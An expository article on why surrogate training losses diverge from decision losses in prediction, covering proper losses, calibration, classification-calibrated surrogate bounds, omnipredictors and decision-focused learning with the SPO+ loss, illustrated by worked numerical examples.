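# Surrogate losses and decision objectives in statistical prediction: why they diverge and how calibrated predictors and omnipredictors narrow the gap

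## Losses, decisions and the gap between them

Statistical prediction uses data on past cases to estimate an unknown outcome in a new one. A hospital might estimate the chance that a patient has a heart condition, and a bank might estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Somebody then acts on the estimate, by ordering a scan or refusing the payment, and the loss from that action depends on the actual outcome. Engineers usually train the predictor to minimise a different measure of error, typically one that is smooth and easy for a computer to handle, and trust that a low error will lead to good actions. It often does, but a predictor can also improve on the training measure and lead to worse actions. Statisticians, operations researchers and computer scientists have each worked out part of the reason.

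### Predictors and losses

In the simplest setting, each case has features x (such as a patient's age and test results) and an outcome y that is either 0 or 1. Cases come from a fixed but unknown distribution. A predictor is a function p that maps features to a forecast probability that y is 1. The user of the forecast then takes an action a, and the decision loss ℓ(a, y) measures how bad that action is when the outcome is y. The expected loss is the average of a loss over all cases, and the decision objective is the expected decision loss of the actions users actually take. A surrogate loss is any other loss used in place of the decision loss during training.

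A learner fixes a hypothesis class, such as all linear functions of the features or all neural networks with a certain architecture, and searches it for the function with the lowest average loss on the data. The excess risk of that function is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function, inside the class or outside it, could achieve.

Behind the data stands the true conditional probability p*(x), the probability that y is 1 given x. Nobody ever observes it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, start from this difficulty: the records show that it rained on Tuesday, never that Tuesday had a 60% chance of rain. Squared loss, (y − p(x))², gets round the problem to a surprising extent, because its expected value splits in two:

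E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²]

The last term is the randomness of the outcome, which no choice of p changes. Minimising squared loss therefore finds the member of the hypothesis class closest to p*, even though p* does not appear in the data. However, a large total loss could mean that the outcome is close to a coin toss or that the class is too crude to capture a real pattern, and the learner cannot tell which from the total alone.

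Squared loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. Absolute loss, |y − v| for an outcome y and a forecast v, is not proper when y is either 0 or 1. If the true chance of rain is 0.3, the expected absolute loss is 0.3(1 − v) + 0.7v, or 0.3 + 0.4v, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0 instead of 0.3.

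A predictor is calibrated if its forecasts match outcome frequencies. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated predictor gives a 0.7 chance of rain. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every forecast v that the predictor issues. Real predictors are not perfectly calibrated, and the usual measure of their miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average of |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)|. Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.7 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the first group and 25% of the second. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

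### From a forecast to an action

Post-processing turns a forecast into an action by treating the forecast as if it were the true probability. The user picks the action a that minimises p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0), which takes no further data. When the choice is simply whether to act, this comes down to a threshold. Let c0 be the cost of a false positive (acting when y is 0) and c1 the cost of a false negative (failing to act when y is 1), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)c0 and holding back has an expected loss of p·c1. So acting is cheaper when

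p > c0 / (c0 + c1).

Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without it has a loss of 0.9, so the threshold for carrying it is a 0.1 probability of rain. If the forecast is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 with the umbrella and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 without it. The user should therefore carry it, even though the day will probably stay dry.

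Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made the same point with card payments, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs it $20 in customer annoyance if it is legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 payment once it passes about 15%. The same predictor can thus require different thresholds for different payments.

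A threshold of one half is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, gives both errors the same weight. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability). They point out that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

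If a user has only a calibrated forecast to go on, acting when it exceeds c0/(c0 + c1) is the best available rule, even when p is far from p*, though it may still be a poor one. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.05 on half of all days and 0.55 on the other half. A forecaster who can tell these days apart lets the umbrella owner leave the umbrella at home on the drier days, for an average loss of 0.045. A forecaster who announces 0.30 every day is also calibrated, but the owner then carries the umbrella every day and loses 0.07 on average. The difference of 0.025 a day is excess risk, and no post-processing of the constant forecast can remove it.

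### The mean and the median

One number describes the whole distribution of a yes-or-no outcome. No single number does this for richer outcomes, so the training loss determines which part of the distribution the predictor retains. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which, for some fixed x, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls uniformly between 0.8 and 1. The best single guess under squared loss is the mean, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (the paper has 0.45, apparently with the digits swapped). The best guess under absolute loss is the median, which has half the probability on either side. The zeros contribute 0.4 of the probability below the median, so the other 0.1 must come from the interval between 0.8 and 1. That is a sixth of the interval's 0.6, which puts the median a sixth of the way along it, at about 0.833.

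Predicting the mean when the loss is absolute, or the median when it is squared, increases the expected loss. In the example, the mean, 0.54, has an expected absolute loss of 0.432, against 0.377 for the median. The median, 0.833, has an expected squared loss of 0.282, against 0.196 for the mean. Neither number can be calculated from the other alone. An outcome that is always 0.54 has the same mean as the one in the example, but its median is 0.54 instead of 0.833. Similarly, an outcome that is always 0.833 has the same median as the example, but a different mean. Training on squared loss therefore discards information that absolute loss requires, and post-processing cannot recover it.

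The effect can also mislead people who rank forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew the process and reported the true mean each day, with a "pessimist", who reported 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The price had a skewed distribution whose median was less than half its mean, so a constant close to zero could beat the true mean on absolute error. Gneiting advises telling forecasters the loss in advance or naming the feature of the distribution they should report.

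### Four sources of the gap

Writers on proxies and goals often cite the popular form of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original claim, made in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, was narrower. It said that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls estimating, for the Bank of England, a stable relation between the public's demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit, and within a couple of years the relation broke down. Similar relations were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

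In Goodhart's example, banks changed their behaviour when the policy changed. A surrogate loss can diverge from the decision objective even when nobody changes their behaviour, for four separate reasons.

The shape of the loss is one source of the gap. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the hypothesis class, minimising the training loss may give the wrong quantity, such as the mean when a user needs the median. With yes-or-no outcomes, any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability p* minimises) avoids this problem, since each user can apply their own threshold to p*.

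Even a proper loss can lead to poor decisions when the model class is misspecified, meaning that it is too small to contain the truth. Every predictor in the class is then wrong somewhere, and the training loss determines where the chosen predictor errs. Flores and colleagues recount that squared loss is, up to a constant factor, an average of decision losses over all cost ratios, with each decision made at the threshold that matches its cost ratio. A learner that minimises this average may therefore sacrifice accuracy at the one threshold that matters to improve it at thresholds nobody uses.

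In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, Liu (2026) illustrates this with a choice between two roads. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The right choice depends only on whether the second road's expected cost is above or below 1, and it crosses 1 near x = 1. A least-squares fit that tracks the data closely overall puts the crossing at x = 4, and so picks the wrong road between the two crossings. A visibly worse fit with the crossing in the right place gives nearly optimal choices. If the model class had contained the true relation, enough data would have fixed the problem. Lucas Parra and co-authors showed that, in that case, applying the cost threshold to a maximum-likelihood estimate is optimal in the limit of large samples.

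Sometimes the decision loss is unknown at training time. *Omnipredictors* gives the example of an infectious disease test, whose result might help decide whether someone may go for a stroll or whether they may work in a nursing home. Future treatments will also have costs that nobody can list yet. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes it as common for the same predictions to inform several decisions, each with its own loss.

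This is hard to handle with a restricted class, as another example from Gopalan and colleagues shows. Let p*(x) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) for two positive features. A user with threshold t should act when (1 − t)x₁ > t·x₂. The decision boundary is the line x₂ = x₁ at t = 0.5 and the steeper line x₂ = 3x₁ at t = 0.25. A single linear score can only produce parallel boundaries, however the user rescales it, so no one score serves both users. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies whether serving many losses needs more scores than serving one.

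The remaining source of the gap is a recorded outcome that is itself a proxy. Suppose a news site records clicks, but its owners want satisfied readers. Then p* for clicks is a flawless forecast of the wrong event, and more data or a larger model class only brings the predictor closer to p*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a training objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. It draws on theorems in which whether harder optimisation helps or harms depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the two.

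### Why the true probability would suit everyone

For yes-or-no outcomes, the other three sources of the gap all disappear if y is the right outcome and p* is available. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove this by considering one x at a time. At that x, an action a has expected loss p*(x)·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p*(x))·ℓ(a, 0). Post-processing p*(x) means choosing the action that minimizes this sum, so no other rule does better at that x. This holds at every x, and therefore on average. The argument doesn't rely on any property of ℓ, so the same p* gives optimal actions for both the umbrella owner and the bank.

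p* is hard to learn because most combinations of features appear at most once in the data, and a single yes-or-no label carries very little information about a probability. The learner has to use labels from similar cases, which are scarce when there are many features. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classical bound for k features spread evenly over a cube. Even if p* changes only gradually as the features change, the average error of an estimate from n cases cannot, in the worst case, shrink faster than n^(−1/(k+2)). At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature, about 4,000 times with ten, and about 4 million times with twenty.

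That error will lead some user to make worse decisions. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that over proper losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the largest excess risk is at least the square of the average error in p divided by 210, and at most twice the average error. Guaranteeing good decisions to every user is thus about as hard as learning p*. Theorists therefore usually ask only that a predictor do nearly as well as the best member of some hypothesis class.

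Researchers have developed three answers to the gap, all of which take the recorded outcome at face value:

- Keep a convenient surrogate, but choose one for which a theorem guarantees that low excess risk on the surrogate means low excess risk on the decision loss.
- Train on the decision loss itself, so that a limited model is most accurate where accuracy changes the action.
- Learn an omnipredictor, a single predictor that after post-processing does nearly as well as the best rule in a hypothesis class for every loss in a large family, which Gopalan and colleagues first achieved through multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration.

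## The case for a convenient surrogate loss

The traditional defence of surrogate losses is that, with a well-chosen one, the expected decision loss approaches its minimum as training brings the expected surrogate loss to its own. The substitution then makes the computation feasible and, at worst, slows learning somewhat. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gave this view its standard form. The paper's decision loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no decision and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the error rate. Later work extended the theory to errors with unequal weights, provided the weights are known in advance.

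### Why learners do not minimise the error rate directly

Here the outcome y is either −1 or 1, instead of 0 or 1. A classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) and predicts the outcome from its sign. The product α = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is a step function of the margin, flat on both sides of zero. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps that lower the loss, so it cannot work where the loss is flat. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) recall in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, so nobody expects an algorithm to do it quickly on every dataset.

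A surrogate replaces the step with a convex function φ(α), one whose graph never bends downwards. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is zero for margins above 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, AdaBoost (which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote) uses the exponential loss, and least-squares classifiers use the squared loss (1 − α)², sometimes truncated to zero above 1. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average surrogate loss is convex in them, so any local minimum is global and gradient descent can find it. In a neural network, the loss is still convex in the score but not in the weights, so this guarantee no longer holds.

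Bartlett and colleagues also point to a statistical benefit. Some hypothesis classes are so rich that a low error rate on the training data implies nothing about new cases, but minimising a suitable surrogate over the same class can still come with a guarantee.

### Classification-calibrated losses

Consider the cases with one particular x, and let q be the true probability p*(x) that y is 1. A score of α has an expected surrogate loss of

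C(α) = q·φ(α) + (1 − q)·φ(−α).

The right decision is "yes" if q is above one half and "no" if it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call φ classification-calibrated if, for every q other than one half, the lowest value of C(α) among scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest value among all scores. This property is unrelated to the calibration of forecasts. Minimising such a loss at each x therefore gives the right decision. They show that this is the weakest condition that allows any useful guarantee.

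For convex losses, the condition holds exactly when φ is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) is negative. The slope of C at α = 0 is (2q − 1)·φ′(0). If q is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, C slopes downwards at zero, so some positive score does better than zero. Because C is convex, no negative score does better than zero.

The hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses all pass. A loss can fail even if it is convex and always decreasing. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2α) for margins α up to zero and e^(−α) above zero, which gives it a kink at zero. With this loss, the best score is exactly 0 for every q between 1/3 and 2/3, so it is the same for a 40% chance as for a 60% chance.

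### From surrogate risk to error rate

Classification calibration guarantees the right decision when the surrogate loss is at its minimum, which training on a finite dataset never achieves. So a learner needs to know how many extra errors a model might make when its surrogate loss is only close to the minimum.

Let θ = |2q − 1|. If q is 0.7, deciding "yes" is wrong 30% of the time and deciding "no" is wrong 70% of the time, so the wrong decision adds θ = 0.4 to the error rate at that x. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, a score with the wrong sign has an expected surrogate loss of at least φ(0), as the argument about slopes showed. Let H(q) be the lowest value of C(α) over all scores. The excess surrogate loss at x is then at least

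ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

So wherever the model makes the wrong decision, an excess error of θ comes with an excess surrogate loss of at least ψ(θ). The function ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, so by Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) the relation survives averaging over all x:

ψ(excess 0-1 risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no larger function could replace ψ, because for every θ some distribution and model come arbitrarily close to equality.

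For the hinge loss with q above one half, C(α) equals 1 − θα for scores between −1 and 1. Its minimum is 1 − θ, at α = 1, and φ(0) = 1, so ψ(θ) = θ. The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last column shows the largest possible excess error rate when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01.

| Surrogate | φ(α) | Best score at q | ψ(θ) | Excess error at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 1 if q > ½, −1 if q < ½ | θ | 0.01 |
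| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − α)² | 2q − 1 | θ² | 0.10 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ln(q/(1 − q)) | ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) | about 0.12 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | ½ ln(q/(1 − q)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | about 0.14 |

For the exponential loss, for instance, 1 − √(1 − θ²) = 0.01 gives θ² = 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so θ is about 0.14. Reducing the excess surrogate risk a hundredfold, to 0.0001, also reduces the hinge guarantee a hundredfold, but reduces the other three only about tenfold.

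These are worst cases, which require the outcome to be nearly a coin toss at many values of x. If p*(x) is never between 0.4 and 0.6, then θ is always at least 0.2, and with the truncated quadratic loss each wrong decision adds at most 0.2/0.2² = 5 times as much to the error rate as to the surrogate risk. An excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 then guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.0005, instead of 0.01. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves similar linear bounds for the logistic and exponential losses. Bartlett and colleagues cover the cases in between, where near coin tosses occur but are rare, and show that the bound gets closer to linear as they become rarer.

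### Why smooth losses have square-root rates

The hinge loss differs from the others because of how the losses behave near q = ½. When q = 0.55, and so θ = 0.1, a score just below zero gives the wrong decision. The excess surrogate loss of that score is 0.1 for the hinge, 0.01 for the truncated quadratic and about 0.005 for the exponential.

With the truncated quadratic loss, the best score is 2q − 1 = 0.1, so a wrong score just below zero is only about 0.1 away. The excess surrogate loss grows with the square of the distance from the best score, so halving θ leaves only a quarter of the excess. Under the hinge loss, the best score jumps from −1 to 1 as q passes one half, which puts a score just below zero about one unit from the best. The excess grows linearly over that distance with slope θ, so halving θ only halves it.

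Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, generalised this contrast to decisions with finitely many possible actions. A convex, piecewise linear surrogate has a linear bound, provided that minimising it leads to the right decision. A surrogate that is smooth and curves upwards around a score where the best action changes has a bound no better than a square root. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved a matching upper bound, so the rate is exactly a square root for convex, twice continuously differentiable losses whose slope and curvature at zero are not zero. They found the same rate for the common multi-class losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most neural network classifiers.

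Learners can usually reduce a smooth surrogate risk faster than the hinge risk, so the hinge's better bound for converting surrogate risk into error rate is not enough reason for everyone to use it. Frongillo and Waggoner give typical rates, for n training cases, of 1/n for smooth losses and 1/√n for piecewise-linear ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 cases would bring the excess surrogate risk to 0.0001 for a smooth loss and 0.01 for the hinge. The smooth loss's bound takes the square root of 0.0001, which is 0.01, so the two guarantees on the error rate are the same. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) studied the trade-off in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* by rounding off the hinge loss to different degrees. More smoothing weakened the link to the error rate, but made the loss quicker to optimise and improved the guarantee on how well low training loss carries over to new cases.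 When few cases are close to coin tosses, smooth losses can have the advantage, because their bounds improve and the hinge's is already linear.

The hinge loss also discards information. Its best score is 1 whether q is 0.51 or 0.99, so a user whose costs require a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9 cannot recover the right decision from that score. The best score under each of the other three losses determines q exactly. This difference probably matters more than the rate to anyone who doesn't yet know the costs.

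A smooth loss can also have a linear rate. The square-root result depends on the loss being curved at the score where the decision changes, and a smooth loss can be straight there. For example, a convex, smooth version of the hinge loss follows the line 1 − α up to a margin of ½, then the curve ½(1.5 − α)² until it reaches zero at 1.5. At a score of ½ its expected value is 1 − θ/2, so ψ(θ) is at least θ/2, and an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.02. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs convex, smooth losses with linear bounds for more general prediction tasks, which many earlier papers had implied was impossible.

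### When the hypothesis class is too small

All these bounds measure excess risk relative to the minimum over all functions. In practice, training searches only a restricted class, where the lowest surrogate risk may be far above that minimum. When it is, the inequality still holds, but its right-hand side no longer shrinks to zero, and the model with the lowest surrogate risk in the class can be a very poor classifier.

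Ben-David and colleagues show how bad this can be with a single feature x and a linear score. Using 0.1 for both of the quantities that they leave free, the data are:

- 45% of cases at x = 0.1, all with outcome 1
- 45% of cases at x = −0.1, all with outcome −1
- 5% of cases at x = −1, all with outcome 1
- 5% of cases at x = 1, all with outcome −1

The best linear rule predicts "yes" to the right of zero and has an error rate of 10%. Let the score be w·x (a constant term doesn't help, because the data are symmetric). The average surrogate loss is 0.9φ(0.1w) + 0.1φ(−w), and its slope at w = 0 is (0.09 − 0.1)·φ′(0) = −0.01·φ′(0). For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, φ′(0) is negative, so the slope is positive and a negative w minimizes the average loss. The resulting rule predicts "yes" to the left of zero and is wrong 90% of the time.

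The few distant cases outweigh the central ones because a linear score is ten times as large at 1 as at 0.1. With the hinge loss, for instance, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.99 at w = −1, while every positive w gives at least 1. An unrestricted function could classify every case correctly with a hinge loss of zero, so the excess error rate is 0.9 and the excess hinge risk is 0.99. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues therefore holds but is of no use here. Ben-David and colleagues move the central cases closer to zero and make the distant ones rarer, which brings the error rate of the surrogate's minimiser as close to 100% as they like, while the best linear rule makes almost no errors.

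H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the hypothesis class, try to repair the theory by comparing a model with the best member of its own class. They contain an extra term, the minimizability gap. To calculate it, take the lowest expected loss that any single member of the class achieves, and subtract the expected loss from choosing the best member separately at each x. The gap is thus the price of having to use one function everywhere, and it is zero for the class of all functions. For the hinge loss and linear scores of any size, the bound is

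(excess error rate within the class) + (0-1 gap) ≤ (excess hinge risk within the class) + (hinge gap).

In the example, a linear score can fit any single x perfectly, so the gaps equal the lowest risks in the class, which are 0.1 for the 0-1 loss and 0.99 for the hinge loss. The hinge minimiser has no excess hinge risk within the class, so by the bound its error rate exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. The actual difference is 0.8.

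The new bound is no stronger than the old one here. It becomes stronger when the class also limits the score at individual points, because the minimizability gap is then smaller than the full shortfall of the class against all functions. The class can also change the form of the bound. In Zhong's results for linear rules, the hinge guarantee is half as strong if the constant term cannot exceed ½ in absolute value, since the score at x = 0 then never reaches 1. Mao and colleagues argue that the usual smooth losses differ mainly in their minimizability gaps, because they all share the square-root rate. But the gap depends on p*, which nobody observes, and Zhong describes it as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". H-consistency bounds therefore show where a surrogate can fail in a restricted class, but a learner with only a dataset can rarely use them to rule out that failure.

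### Margins, noise and the replies

Ben-David and colleagues obtain a more usable guarantee by assuming that some linear rule classifies most cases correctly by a clear margin. If the features are scaled so that every case lies within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear rule gets all but a fraction ν of cases right by a distance of at least 1/B, then the rule that minimises the hinge loss has an error rate of at most ν(B + 1). No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two (up to an error rate of one half). Some are much worse, with worst-case error that grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for the exponential loss. For example, when ν is 0.001% and B is 1,000, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most about 1%, while minimising the squared hinge loss gives at least 7.8% on some datasets. In the example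 with four groups of cases, ν is 0.1 and B is 10, so the hinge bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

This is a reason to prefer the hinge loss, separate from the square-root rate. When the class is too small, a loss that rises steeply for large negative margins gives a few badly misclassified cases more influence over the rule.

Mislabelled data can cause the same trouble even when a linear rule classifies the clean data perfectly. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) constructs a dataset of four cases with two features, all with outcome 1. One case is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The score f(x) = x₁ classifies all four correctly. Each label is then flipped with some fixed probability below one half, however small. For every convex loss that meets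 mild conditions, there is a γ for which the linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the lowest expected loss misclassifies two of the four original cases.

Giving the three cases near the origin a comfortable margin would require a large w₁, which would greatly increase the loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0). Increasing w₂ adds less loss. It raises the score of the case at (γ, 5γ) by five units for every unit it takes from each case at (γ, −γ). At the minimum, w₂ exceeds w₁, so both cases at (γ, −γ) have negative scores. Long and Servedio show that neither stopping the training early nor limiting the size of the weights helps. Some other boosting algorithms build a branching program instead of minimising a convex loss, and these can provably tolerate this noise.

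The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. Random flips leave the same p*(x) at every point, so the best unrestricted score is the same positive number for all four cases. A score of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ cannot take the same nonzero value at all three locations, although adding a constant term would solve this particular dataset. Long and Servedio make the general point that a flexible function could give every error the same small loss by having equally low confidence everywhere, whereas a linear function must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses.

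Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) replied in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*. They argue that the linear model class is at fault, not the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. They support this by extending the original result and introducing a new boosting algorithm for convex losses. The reply is persuasive about the cause, but how much it helps depends on whether the learner can change the model class. A clinic that needs a scoring rule its staff can add up by hand has to use a linear one, so the original warning still applies to it.

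Defenders of surrogates can reply more broadly that the class should grow with the data. Richer classes come closer to the unrestricted minimum, where the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is useful again. Ben-David and colleagues object that, without strong assumptions about the data, such arguments usually establish only what happens in the limit. Whether today's large neural networks are already rich enough is largely an empirical question. The defenders can also fairly point out that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so it is not a practical alternative.

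### Rankings and adversarial inputs

Frongillo and Waggoner note that every decision loss with finitely many outcomes and actions has a piecewise-linear surrogate that leads to the right decision, and operations researchers have built surrogates for optimisation problems such as choosing a route. But for some decisions a convex surrogate is inconvenient, because the model may have to output many scores instead of one. Search engines, for example, commonly rank r documents by scoring each one and sorting by score. In *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) studied two common measures of ranking quality: the number of pairs in the wrong order, and mean average precision, which favours rankings with the relevant documents near the top. For both, they prove that a convex surrogate can guarantee the best ranking only if the model learns a number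 of scores that grows with the square of r. For 100 documents, that means thousands of scores, up to a constant factor, instead of 100.

In adversarially robust classification, a decision counts as wrong if a small change to the features could make it wrong. In this setting, no convex surrogate leads to the best classifier for every distribution. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, adds that the known failures are atypical (in one, the two classes have the same distribution) and that certain non-convex losses avoid them.

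## The case for training on the decision loss itself

A learner who knows which decision the predictions will inform can train the model on the loss from that decision. Operations researchers call this decision-focused learning. Its advocates accept that a limited model will make some errors, and they want those errors to fall where they do the least harm to the decision.

### From predicted costs to a decision

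Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, set out the standard version. A decision w is a list of quantities, such as the amount of traffic to send along each road. It must lie in a known feasible set S, which might contain every route from a depot to a customer. The vector c gives the cost of each unit, and nobody knows it when the decision is due. The total cost is c·w, each quantity times its unit cost, added up. The pipeline has three steps:

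1. A model turns the features x into predicted costs ĉ.
2. A solver finds w*(ĉ), the feasible decision that would be cheapest if the predictions were right.
3. The user carries out that decision and pays its true cost, c·w*(ĉ).

Because the total is linear in c, the expected cost of any decision depends only on the conditional mean E[c | x]. A model that predicted this mean exactly would give the best decision at every x, so analysts usually fit the model by least squares and ignore the solver during training.

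Elmachtoub and Grigas instead score a prediction by the SPO loss (for "Smart Predict-then-Optimize"):

SPO loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

This is the extra cost of deciding from the prediction instead of the true c. The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so minimising the expected SPO loss is the same as minimising the decision objective.

The choice between two roads in Liu's tutorial shows how training on the decision loss differs from least squares. In a version small enough to check by hand, x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The first road always costs 1. The second costs 6.5 when x = 0 and 0.5 otherwise, so the user should take it unless x = 0. The model must predict the second road's cost as a linear function of x.

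| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Mean squared error | Average SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost of second road | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Least-squares line, 4.7 − 1.8x | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Another line, 3.75 − 3x | 3.75 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −5.25 | 12.1 | 0 |

The least-squares line puts the second road's cost above 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, so the user takes the first road, which costs 0.5 more than the second both times. The other line fits far worse, with a squared error higher even than the 6.75 from predicting the average cost of 2 at every x. But the other line's predictions are always on the correct side of 1, so the user never takes the more costly road.

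Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 observations and a separate line for each road. Any pair of lines that crosses between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 has zero SPO loss on their data, however far the lines are from the points.

### Why gradient descent stalls

At x = 2 the least-squares line predicts 1.1. If a training step lowers that to 1.05, the user still takes the first road and the loss stays the same. Once the prediction drops below 1, the user switches roads and the average loss jumps from 0.25 to 0.125. The gradient of the SPO loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the learner cannot use it to determine which way to move.

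Larger linear problems behave the same way. When S has flat sides, the solver can always find an optimal decision at a corner of S. Each corner is optimal for a cone of cost vectors, so moving ĉ within a cone doesn't change the decision. Even after averaging over random costs at a given x, the loss stays constant within each cone, because all cases with that x share one prediction.

Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the SPO loss reduces to the 0-1 loss when the decision is one-dimensional and the cost is either −1 or 1. Minimising the SPO loss exactly is therefore at least as hard as finding the classifier with the fewest errors.

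### The SPO+ surrogate

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the SPO loss with a convex upper bound, the SPO+ loss. Write z(c) for the lowest possible cost, c·w*(c). The decision w = w*(ĉ) is optimal for ĉ, so ĉ·w = z(ĉ), and for any number α the SPO loss equals

(c − αĉ)·w + α·z(ĉ) − z(c).

They then make three changes, none of which can lower this expression:

1. Replace the first term by its largest value over all of S. If S has flat sides, the SPO loss does not increase at all once α is large enough (with ties broken in the least favourable way).
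2. Set α = 2. Multiplying ĉ by a positive number doesn't change the decision, so the model can largely make up for a modest α by scaling up its predictions.
3. Replace z(ĉ) by ĉ·w*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that was truly best. This is at least as large as z(ĉ), and it is linear in ĉ where z(ĉ) is concave, which makes the whole expression convex.

The result is

SPO+ loss = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c).

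In the road example, let ŷ be the predicted cost of the second road. When the true cost is 0.5, the SPO+ loss is max(0, 2ŷ − 1.5). At ŷ = 1.1 the loss is 0.7 with a slope of 2, so gradient descent lowers the prediction until it reaches 0.75. When the true cost is 6.5, the loss is max(0, 7.5 − 2ŷ), which is zero from 3.75 upwards. The line 3.75 − 3x meets all these conditions, so its SPO+ loss is zero, while the least-squares line averages 1.25. With two options, SPO+ is always a hinge loss with a slope of 2. It reaches zero only when the predicted difference in cost has the right sign and is at least half as large as the true difference, so the required margin grows with the cost of a mistake.

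For a general problem, one valid gradient is 2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)). Each training step uses the solver to find the best decision under the costs 2ĉ − c and compares it with the best decision under the true costs c. The step then raises the predicted cost of whatever only the first decision uses and lowers that of whatever only the second uses. Training therefore requires solving an optimisation problem for every case at every step, whereas least squares needs no solver until the model is in use.

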